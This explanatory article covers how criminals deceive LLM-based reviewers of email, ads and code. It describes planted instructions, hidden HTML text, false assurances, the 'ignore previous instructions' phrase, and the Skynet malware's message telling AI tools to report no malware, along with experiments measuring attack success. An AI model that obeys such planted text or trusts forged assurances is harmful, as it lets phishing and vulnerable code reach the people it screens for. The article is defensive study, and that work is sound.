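# How criminals and hostile states deceive security systems built on language models

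## Language models as security reviewers, and why the evidence can mislead them

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what follows a sequence of text fragments. Security teams now use language models to examine emails, files, websites, advertisements and source code for signs of crime. An automated reviewer uses a language model to examine material from an untrusted party and give a verdict, such as "phishing" or "harmless". Other software then blocks or releases the material according to that verdict. Phishing means using a false identity to obtain passwords or money, often through an email and a website that imitate a known company's.

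Language models came into this work because older filters depend on features and reference sets fixed in advance. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) explain in *Clouding the Mirror*, a study of phishing-site detection from the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, that systems built on lists of known brands, logos and templates tend to miss new kinds of site. A language model can infer which company a page imitates and what the attacker wants from visitors. But it draws these inferences from words the attacker chose, possibly with the model in mind.

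### One email through an automated reviewer

Suppose someone sends an employee a message that claims to be from a parcel company. The message asks for a small customs payment and links to a page that collects card details. Before it reaches the inbox, the employer's mail system passes it to an automated reviewer.

The operator, here the employer or a security company it pays, has written instructions in advance for the model to judge whether an email is phishing and to give its verdict and reason in separate fields of a fixed format. When the email arrives, ordinary software extracts the sender's name and address, the subject line, the links and the body, which is usually in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The software then combines the instructions and the extracted material into the prompt, the single text containing everything the model reads before it answers. Markers in the prompt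 show where the email begins and ends.

Another program cuts the prompt into tokens, fragments that are often parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model receives these numbers in one long row. The row has a maximum length, called the context window, so a very long email may lose some of its text before review. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the system picks one and adds it to the row, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

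The mail system then checks the verdict field. It quarantines the email if the verdict is "phishing" and delivers it if the verdict is "harmless". If the field is missing or the answer breaks the format, a system that the operator has set to fail open delivers the email, while one set to fail closed holds it back. Koide and colleagues built their test system for websites the same way. They gave the model a page's source code, a screenshot and the web address, and asked for a structured answer containing a true-or-false value and a rationale.

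The suspect wrote nearly everything the model reads about the parcel email, including the subject line, the body, the link addresses and any text inside the markup. The suspect can't control some other useful facts, such as the registration date of the sender's domain, but the operator has to collect those separately.

### Where these reviewers work in 2026

Most figures for adoption cover artificial intelligence of every kind, including older statistical classifiers as well as language models. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, with phishing detection the most common use at 52%. The security company Darktrace asked about generative AI, which includes language models. Its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI has a role in 77% of security stacks, the sets of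 tools that organisations run. The two percentages match by coincidence, since the questions differ, and Darktrace's figure would include a tool that only summarises alerts.

Fewer organisations appear to use AI for the central work of detection. *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools*, published by BetaNews, reports on a survey of over 700 security leaders by Gurucul, another vendor. It found that 87% were deploying, piloting or evaluating AI tools for security operations, but only 31% used them across core detection and response. As use has grown, more practitioners have encountered failures. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, found that 63% had met significant shortcomings of AI in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

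In Darktrace's survey, 86% of respondents did not allow AI to take even small remedial actions without human oversight. That oversight covers only the emails a model has flagged. An email the model judges harmless raises no alert, so an attacker who fools the model also avoids human review unless the recipient reports the email.

Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* states that by the end of 2025 the company reviewed most Responsive Search Ads, one of its advertising formats, instantly and blocked harmful ones at submission. Its Gemini models weigh an ad's content alongside signals such as the age of the account and the pattern of the campaign. Google reports that it blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads that year, but does not say how many of those decisions relied on a language model's reading of the text.

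Analysts also use language models to explain what a suspicious program does, and developers use them to audit source code for flaws and malicious changes. Malware authors have tried to exploit this. IT Brew reports that in June 2025 Check Point Research described a malware sample, Skynet, that contained instructions for AI-based security tools to report no malware.

Government agencies also have documented uses for language models, in narrower roles. Since 2 May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has used a language model to process tips the public submits online. According to the DHS inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a category from a predefined list. Analysts then review the tip. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that ICE deportation officers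 have a separate generative AI tool that extracts information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS classes 35 law enforcement uses in the same inventory as high impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS does not class tip processing as high impact.

A team at the University of New South Wales has built a system called Neon for Papua New Guinea's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions. Its developers explain in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Age of Digital National AML Risk Assessments Has Arrived* (2026) that a language model reads those reports and extracts the offence, the offender's characteristics and the companies involved, for use in a national assessment of money-laundering risk. Germany's unit is still considering how it could use language models, according to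 AML Intelligence. Over the past two years, banks have started using language models to draft the suspicious transaction reports they send to such units, The Decoder reports, and Austrac, the Australian regulator, has warned banks against sending it low-quality computer-generated reports.

According to published descriptions, the American and Papua New Guinean systems use language models to sort and summarise. A misled model could still do harm in that role. Anyone can submit a tip to ICE, and the categories are meant to help analysts find urgent tips sooner, so a miscategorised tip may wait.

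### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and evidence

In the prompt about the parcel email, the operator's instructions and the sender's words stand in the same row of tokens. What the model computes is

P(next token | all tokens so far)

and nothing in that expression records who wrote a token or what authority the writer had. Developers try to supply the information with role markers, which label a stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user or an outside source. The markers are themselves tokens in the row. Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over conflicting text. Such training shifts probabilities. An answer that follows the operator becomes likelier and an answer that follows the email becomes less likely, but no rule in the program forbids the model to follow the email.

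In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models keep track of the markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the wording stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put text that sounded like a user's request inside the markers for tool output, which label web pages and other outside material. In three of the models, the classifier still gave a probability of 79% to 88% that the text belonged to the user, so the models had, in effect, identified the source by the style.

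The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent, a language model that can use tools as well as write text, send confidential data to an outsider. The attempts that produced the least confusion about the source succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% for those that produced the most. A missing boundary makes every such attack possible in principle, but how often an attack works depends heavily on its wording.

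Programmers have solved a problem with databases that looks much the same. A website may build a command in SQL, the language of databases, by joining its own text to a name that a visitor has typed. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database may execute it, even if it deletes the whole table of users. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then fills the slot without interpreting the text as part of the command.

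In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. The term now means text written to make a model depart from its operator's instructions. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do so, even when the model had been warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison hoped for the equivalent of a parameterised query, with one field for instructions and another for data, but a reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had two such fields and remained vulnerable. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.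 By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data in this way was extremely difficult on current architectures, and perhaps impossible.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, turned that doubt into official advice on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that experienced web developers take the comparison with SQL injection too literally. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. A parameterised query works because it enforces this existing difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, marking the data and scanning for attacks all try to impose the distinction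 on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

He instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should therefore limit what a deceived model can do, and if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

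The argument is strong as a description of current models. Its forecast is weaker, because nobody has shown that a model with a built-in separation cannot exist, and David C himself hedges it with "a good chance". The advice is also harder to apply to a reviewer than to most other systems. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An operator can take away a reviewer's tools to follow this rule, but the reviewer still has to give a verdict, which is itself a privilege. For example, a model that clears email has to read what senders write, even though no sender has the right to clear their own email.

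A firm boundary between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem. A parameterised query prevents a database from executing a visitor's name as code, but the name can still be false. Similarly, a sentence that describes a phishing page as a security training exercise gives the model false evidence rather than a command. Koide and colleagues found that such claims were the most effective technique in their experiments.

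### Text that only the model reads

The employee who opens the parcel email sees a logo, two sentences and a payment button. The HTML can also contain comments, metadata, elements that the mail program never displays, and words in a tiny font or in almost the same colour as the background. If the operator feeds the raw HTML to the model, the model reads all of it. Koide and colleagues call this difference perceptual asymmetry.

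Hidden text is important to attackers because a phishing page still has to fool its victims, and a visible instruction for security software to approve the page would put many of them off. In the experiments, text in metadata, scripts, comments or undisplayed elements also generally misled the models more often than text that a browser renders on the page.

An operator could respond by showing the model a screenshot instead of the source code. The model would then lose useful evidence, such as where a button's link really leads. Faint or tiny text would also remain in the image. Koide and colleagues report that models with weak vision often failed to read such text, which protected them, while models with better vision, which should be better at recognising imitation pages, read it and could be deceived by it. Web addresses create a milder difference between what people notice and what the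 model uses, because people can see them but seldom examine them, whereas a phishing detector treats them as important evidence.

Attackers have begun to act on this. In May 2026, the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails whose senders had hidden a newsletter, and in one case an entire romance novel, in a font too small for people to see. Its engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew that the company had not seen the trick succeed.

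### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Goodside's translation trick was a direct injection, in which the person writing to the model is the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described how a stranger could instead plant instructions in a web page or email that an application fetches for an innocent user. The paper named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read the page open in a user's browser, and instructions on the page influenced it even when the user could not see them. The paper also listed emails processed by automated spam detection as a delivery route. Automated reviewers usually face the indirect form, because suspects always have access to the evidence but rarely to the model.

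A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. According to Greshake and colleagues, ChatGPT users adopted the word shortly after the service's release, typically for invented scenarios in which the chatbot had no restrictions. People soon confused jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Willison (2024) objected in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters built into the model itself (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

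Writers still disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, admits that he had long thought it was, until a public conversation changed his mind. The vendor Pillar Security notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, still classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The classification has some logic, since both kinds of attack work through crafted text. Willison's distinction is more useful to someone defending a system, because it identifies whose rules the attack breaks. The parcel email breaks the mail operator's rules without making the model do anything its developer trained it to refuse, so better training to refuse dangerous requests would not have stopped it.

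### What an attacker may want

The sender of the parcel email wants the model to wrongly judge it harmless. When that happens, the model answers in the right format and the software, working as designed, delivers the email. This result is the hardest to notice afterwards because no error appears in any log.

An attacker may do just as well if the model gives no verdict at all. Text in an email can make the model refuse the task, answer in the wrong format or run until it exceeds its limits. Koide and colleagues found cases where the model's rationale still listed signs of phishing, but the software that had to read its structured answer couldn't use it. Whether this helps the attacker depends on whether the operator has set the system to deliver emails that get no verdict (failing open) or block them (failing closed).

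Some reviewers are agents that can open attachments, run commands, search internal records or message colleagues. An attacker may try to use the evidence under review to make the agent take an unauthorised action, such as sending those records outside the organisation. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker could do as much damage as someone with direct access to the same tools.

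A different person seeks forbidden help, namely a customer who wants an AI service to assist with a crime. The model is trained to refuse such requests, and the service often also uses a misuse classifier, a model that checks requests or answers for forbidden uses. This classifier is itself an automated reviewer, and the customer writes the requests it examines, just as the sender writes the email.

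### How to count the errors

Claims about these systems rest on a few ratios, which the invented counts below illustrate. An operator reviews 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. Researchers then resend those 100 emails with a payload in each. A payload is the part of an email, file or page that someone wrote to mislead the model.

| Emails | Flagged as phishing | Passed as harmless | No valid verdict | Total |
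|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99 | 9,791 | 10 | 9,900 |
| Phishing | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| The same phishing emails with a payload | 50 | 38 | 12 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the system flags. Here it is 90 of 100, or 90%, and it falls to 50% with the payload. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags, which is 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Because most mail is harmless, even this low rate means that 99 of the 189 alarms the system raises in the original 10,000 emails are false.

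The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, so it depends on the intention. If only a false harmless verdict counts, the rate in the table is 38%. Koide and colleagues count every answer other than a correct "phishing" verdict, on the ground that a refusal or a broken answer also defeats an automated system:

attack success rate = (attacked pages without a correct "phishing" verdict) ÷ (all attacked pages)

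That count gives a rate of 50%, but only 38 of the 100 emails reach anyone in a system that fails closed. The payload also can't have caused all 50 failures, since 10 of the 100 emails escaped detection without one.

Koide and colleagues avoided that last confusion by first testing their imitation login pages without any payload. All four models identified every page as phishing in all five trials. The researchers then made 2,000 versions by putting each of 25 messages in eight places on pages that imitated ten brands. With simple instructions to the model, the attack success rate ranged from 39.9% for the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 to 84.7% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Perfect detection of ordinary phishing pages therefore did not predict resistance to these attacks. Newer models may do better, but the 25 messages were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker would have kept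 changing the attack in response to the defence.

A detection rate from a live service needs even more caution. Google says its systems caught over 99% of the advertisements that broke its policies in 2025 before anyone saw them. Calculating that percentage requires the total number of harmful advertisements, but a company can count only those that it or someone else eventually recognised. An advertisement that deceived the reviewer and drew no complaint is missing from both the number caught and the total.

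## Planted instructions and false assurances

The sender of the parcel email can mislead the automated reviewer in two simple ways. One is to plant an instruction, usually hidden from the employee, to return the verdict "harmless". The other is to give a false assurance, for example that the employer's security team has approved the email or that it is part of a phishing drill.

A model may ignore a planted instruction and still believe a false assurance. Training a model to disregard instructions does little against assurances, because they look like the evidence the operator wants it to weigh. An honest sender might truthfully say the same thing, since security departments do send their staff simulated phishing emails, and programmers do note in their code that a colleague has checked it.

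Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the weight that such a claim deserves:

odds that the item is harmless, given the claim = odds without the claim × (share of harmless items that carry the claim ÷ share of harmful items that carry it)

Suppose the rest of an email suggests a 10% chance that it is harmless, or odds of 1 to 9. If harmless emails carried the claim ten times as often as harmful ones, the odds would rise to 10 to 9, a chance of about 53%. But a criminal can type the claim as easily as anyone else. Once criminals use it as often as honest senders do, the ratio is 1 and the chance should stay at 10%.

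A language model does not use this formula. Most of the people who wrote its training text had no reason to deceive a security reviewer, so the model may give an assurance as much weight as it would deserve from an honest person. This would fit the phishing-site experiments by Koide and colleagues, in which false claims about a page's purpose misled models more than any other technique.

### What attackers have tried

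The Skynet malware relied only on a planted instruction. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program looked for signs that it was running in an analyst's test environment, tried to read a file of login keys and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. But it only printed what it had read, and parts of it seemed unfinished, so the researchers suspected it was an experiment or part of something larger.

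Skynet's code contained a message telling any language model that examined it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the message on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The test covered only those two models and one clumsy message. The researchers thought the message had probably not come close to working, but they expected better attempts to follow.

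The email security company StrongestLayer found a large block of hidden text in an email sent on 6 September 2025, which posed as an invoice from the travel company Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* explains that the text instructed the model to classify the email as benign. The text also included a ready-made analysis that described the email as a standard notice from a business partner and rated the risk as low. A model that rejected the instruction would still have this analysis in its input, worded much as its own might be.

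The email's attachment exploited Follina, a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file that contained another injection. SC Media writes that the attack used injections "to bypass" AI scanners, but names no scanner that let the email through. StrongestLayer documented the attempt, but it is unknown whether it worked on any scanner.

A scam advertisement discovered in December 2025 relied much more on assurances. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's source code contained 24 injection attempts, and the attackers had labelled their methods. In some of the hidden text, they claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. In another attempt, they imitated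 the structured result that a reviewing system might use to record its approval.

In a heading, Unit 42 calls this case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but its researchers write below it that they know of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. On other websites, too, they mostly found injections that claimed false authority, for instance by presenting a malicious request as a security update or a compliance task.

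Scholten and Filar (2026), two employees of Sublime Security, reported a more unusual approach that June in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. The emails they describe offered a shared document and led, through a Google address, to a page for stealing passwords. Below a long blank space, the emails contained a passage disguised as data from the user's web browser. The passage continued in the voice of an AI assistant, which explained how it used this data and said that it ignored any embedded instructions.

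Scholten and Filar believe the attacker wanted the model to mistake these sentences for its own reasoning. That could work in principle, because Ye and colleagues found that models infer who wrote a text partly from its style. But the purpose is still a guess, and Scholten and Filar mention that the fake browser data might also help the attacker track which phishing kit was in use. Sublime's product flagged the emails, and the hidden passage was itself one of the warning signs, along with the suspicious redirect and a sender who had never written to the company before.

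The most recent case had a different target, the AI assistant that summarises the recipient's inbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The emails looked like internal correspondence from a public-sector organisation and carried a password-protected attachment, which conventional scanners have trouble inspecting. They also contained hidden text addressed to the assistant, which might then present the email as legitimate or urgent and so send a recipient who had overlooked it back to it.

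Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that gave such a summary. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text took control of an email summariser every time. The test makes the danger plausible, but the summariser had no protection against injection, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

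These reports can't show how often such attacks succeed, because a security company mostly learns about the attacks that it or its product catches. But they suggest that attackers are moving away from blunt commands. Sublime's Bertiger and Wescott wrote in May 2026 that they rarely saw the well-known "ignore previous instructions" injection, putting it at less than 1% without saying of what total. They think this is probably because developers now prepare for such commands by default. Sublime more often finds harmless filler text with no orders or assurances.

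### Thornton's experiment with source code

An experiment can count failures that a vendor never sees. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested language models that look for security flaws in source code by putting false assurances in the comments, the notes programmers write for one another. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so a dishonest programmer can write anything in them without changing the flaw.

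Thornton wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known vulnerability. He made several versions of every program that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, while others had accurate, neutral or subtly misleading ones. The main deceptive version mixed assurances with orders. Its comments claimed that security staff had approved the code, cited invented ticket numbers and stated that other systems already filtered out dangerous input. Some also told the reviewer not to flag the flaw.

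For the first 30 programs he added three more elaborate deceptions: forged review records with named reviewers, long and accurate comments on harmless parts of the code that drew attention away from the flaw, and citations of real security standards in support of a false technical argument. Five commercial and three open-source models produced 9,366 evaluations, of which 417 ended in errors, mainly because one company's service was unstable.

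The main comparison used McNemar's exact test, a test for paired results. Each model reviewed each program twice, once without comments and once with deceptive ones. The test counts only the programs whose result changed, because an unchanged result gives no evidence that the comments helped or hurt detection. If the comments make no difference, a changed result is as likely to be a newly missed flaw as a newly caught one. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

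After Thornton added the deceptive comments, DeepSeek Chat, for example, missed one flaw it had previously caught and caught five it had previously missed. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as five to one in 14 of 64 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.219, far above 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance.

| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, deceptive comments | Lost | Gained | p-value |
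|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

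No model showed a significant effect from the deceptive comments. With the comments present, the eight models together lost 48 detections and gained 53. The weaker models missed far more flaws from the start, but the comments did not clearly make them worse.

The result is strong evidence against a collapse in detection, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. Thornton thinks the effect would matter in practice at five additional misses in 100 programs. But if a model had lost five detections and gained none, the p-value would have been 0.063, which is not significant by the usual standard. The test was even weaker for the open-source models, whose results changed more often in both directions. Qwen's results changed on 22 programs, so a decline would have been significant only with at least 17 losses and at most 5 gains, a net loss of at least 12 flaws.

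Thornton concluded that forged records and technical arguments worked no better than simple false comments. The commercial models found a larger share of the flaws when faced with these elaborate deceptions than they did in the full set of uncommented programs, but he traced most of the difference to the choice of programs. The elaborate deceptions appeared only in the first 30 programs, which included none of the difficult Java ones. Even without comments, the models found 98.0% of the flaws in those 30, against 90.5% in the other 70.

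With the standard instructions, there were 14 cases in which a commercial model found a flaw in the bare code but missed it when the code included deceptive comments. Three models missed the flaw in the same Java program, which was in a multi-step check of users' permissions. When Thornton's instructions warned the models to treat every comment as untrusted, the number of such cases fell to 4. These cases deserve more attention than the averages because an attacker who could try out comments before submitting them would look for them. Thornton fixed his comments in advance, so he did not test that kind of attacker.

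His programs were also easier to review than most real software. He wrote them all himself, typically in 15 to 60 lines, with one flaw in each. He ran each tested combination of model, program version and instructions only once, and a script counted a flaw as found if the answer contained one of several keywords. He tested the three open-source models only on the uncommented and the main deceptive versions, with the standard instructions.

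The set also contained no safe programs, so Thornton could not measure false positives. This is a serious gap because some models flag nearly everything, and such a model would have looked excellent in Thornton's experiment. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on real files from before and after a security repair. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the repaired ones.

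### The four defences Thornton tested

In another 4,646 evaluations, Thornton tested four ways of protecting the reviewer and reported results for four of the commercial models. One defence uses static analysis, in which conventional software searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. The last column shows how many flaws each defence caught, out of those missed in the main deceptive version.

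| Defence | How it works | Detection rate | Missed flaws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment stripping | Software deletes all comments before the review | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Double review | The model reviews the code with and without comments, and either review can report a flaw | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Static analysis | The prompt lists suspicious lines found by conventional tools and asks the model to check them | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
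| Comment warnings | Software searches the comments for about 30 suspicious patterns and warns the model | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

Thornton recommends static analysis, which had the best result and needed only one review per program. But he had confirmed in advance that static analysis tools could detect all 100 flaws, so the model always received a correct hint about where to look. These tools miss many flaws in real code, so the result in practice would probably be lower than 96.9%.

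He advises against stripping comments because it lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93.0% to 89.0%. The evidence for this is weak. Stripping the comments leaves bare code, on which DeepSeek had already scored 89.0%. In the paired test, the difference between the two rates could easily have been chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both did better with the comments removed than with the deceptive comments in place.

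The recovery figures also don't match Thornton's main results. He counts 57 missed flaws in the main deceptive version, but the main results imply only about 35 for all five commercial models. He explains the zero for comment warnings by saying that deception had not caused the misses, although some of them appeared only when the deceptive comments were present. Many others clearly had nothing to do with comments. For instance, the models often missed race conditions, where something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

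### Do verdicts that can be checked resist deception?

Thornton explains his result by saying that claims about code can be checked. A program either contains a vulnerability or does not, and the model can compare a comment with the code beside it. He contrasts this with reviews of scientific papers, which are partly a matter of opinion and may be easier for an attacker to influence.

Peer review provides a natural test of planted instructions, because some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own manuscripts, for example as white text on a white page. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, now classes such instructions as research misconduct. Thornton's main example of hidden instructions changing a subjective verdict comes from Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks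 on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025). Keuper collected 1,000 reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, written by a wide range of models, and found that very simple hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%.

That number is less striking than it looks, because Keuper also found that many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden instruction. An attack could raise those models' acceptance rates by less than five percentage points. Numerical ratings have more room to rise, but studies disagree about how much they do. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested a plain instruction to write a positive review in 1,441 papers and found that the average rating rose by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a much larger rise, from 5.34 to 7.99. *Publish to Perish*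 (2025), which tested commercial models mainly on 26 papers, reports that several attacks had little effect.

Subjective verdicts can therefore change a lot, but they do not always. The comparison with Thornton's experiment is also loose, because the hidden text in manuscripts was mostly orders, Thornton's comments relied mainly on assurances, and the models differed. To isolate the effect of whether a verdict can be checked, researchers would have to give the same models both tasks and use the same kind of deception in each.

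Experiments that stayed with code pose a more direct challenge. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models real functions from before and after a security repair, together with notes that appeared to come from a static analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either claim by reading the function.

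Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered DeepSeek's detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points and that of four of seven other models by 13 to 19 points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the model tended to look for the check and find it. An assurance gave it no such reason to look, so being able to verify the claim offered little protection.

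Liu and Gao presented their falsehoods as the output of a tool, which may deserve more trust than a programmer's comment, so their result does not simply overturn Thornton's. But they also cite a study, ALIBI, in which invented safety claims in ordinary comments helped vulnerable code get past language models. In Liu and Gao's experiments, telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, while a second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

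The effect of an assurance also depends on its source and the effort behind it. Alexopoulos and colleagues added a firm statement to the prompt, next to the operator's instructions, that a file lacked a particular kind of flaw. The detection rate fell from 96.8% to 53.8% for DeepSeek V3 and from 95.7% to 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the six models. A suspect can't normally write in that part of the prompt, so this test measures how models respond to a misinformed operator.

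The researchers then acted as attackers, submitting code changes that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into private copies of real projects, where two widely used AI review tools examined them. False descriptions based on fixed templates did not work and sometimes aroused suspicion, much as Thornton would have predicted. But when the researchers had a language model revise the descriptions after each rejection, 32 of the 33 changes passed. Stripping the descriptions before review restored detection in every affected case, a better result than Thornton got from stripping.

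A model that reviews email usually has less to check than one that reviews code. It can compare the links in the parcel email with the company named as the sender. But if the sender writes that the email is part of a phishing drill, the model can't tell from the email alone whether that is true. The mail system would need a list of planned drills from the security department.

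## Hiding harmful material among harmless material

The sender of the parcel email could also mislead the model reviewing it by surrounding the request for card details with harmless text, so that the request is a smaller part of what the model reads. The sender doesn't have to give the model an order or an assurance. Spammers used this method against simpler filters long before anyone checked email with a language model.

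### Good words in spam

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a statistical method that learns from labelled emails how often each word occurs in spam and in honest mail. The filter scores a new email by adding one number for every word:

score = ln(P(spam) ÷ P(honest)) + the sum, over all words in the email, of ln(P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | honest))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam email contains the word. A score above zero means the email is more likely spam than honest. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence.

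Suppose that spam and honest mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. An email contains two words that are each 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in honest mail. Each adds ln 20, or about 3.0, which gives a score of about 6.0 and odds of 400 to 1 that the email is spam. The spammer then adds nine words that are each twice as likely to appear in honest mail. Each subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, and the nine together lower the score to about −0.2. The filter now passes the email, although it still contains both incriminating words. Each added word is only weak evidence that the email is honest, but the filter doesn't limit how much weak evidence can add up, so the spammer can add as many words as necessary.

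Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words such an attack needs. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users. Both methods add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

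Random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Common English words got spam past the filters, but the spammer needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list of these, 112 words were enough to get past the naive Bayes filter and 149 to get past the maximum entropy filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones were blocked needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but this took more than 60,000 test messages.

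The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but attackers could defeat it more easily using test messages because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on ordinary spam was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter resisted attack. Accuracy was also a poor guide to resistance for the phishing-site detectors that Koide and colleagues tested two decades later.

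Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The strongest attacks had reduced the spam that the filters blocked, by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they originally had. But the attacker in the experiment could not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek also considered searching emails for lists of unrelated words, but doubted it would help, because a spammer could copy paragraphs from the internet that happened to contain the right words.

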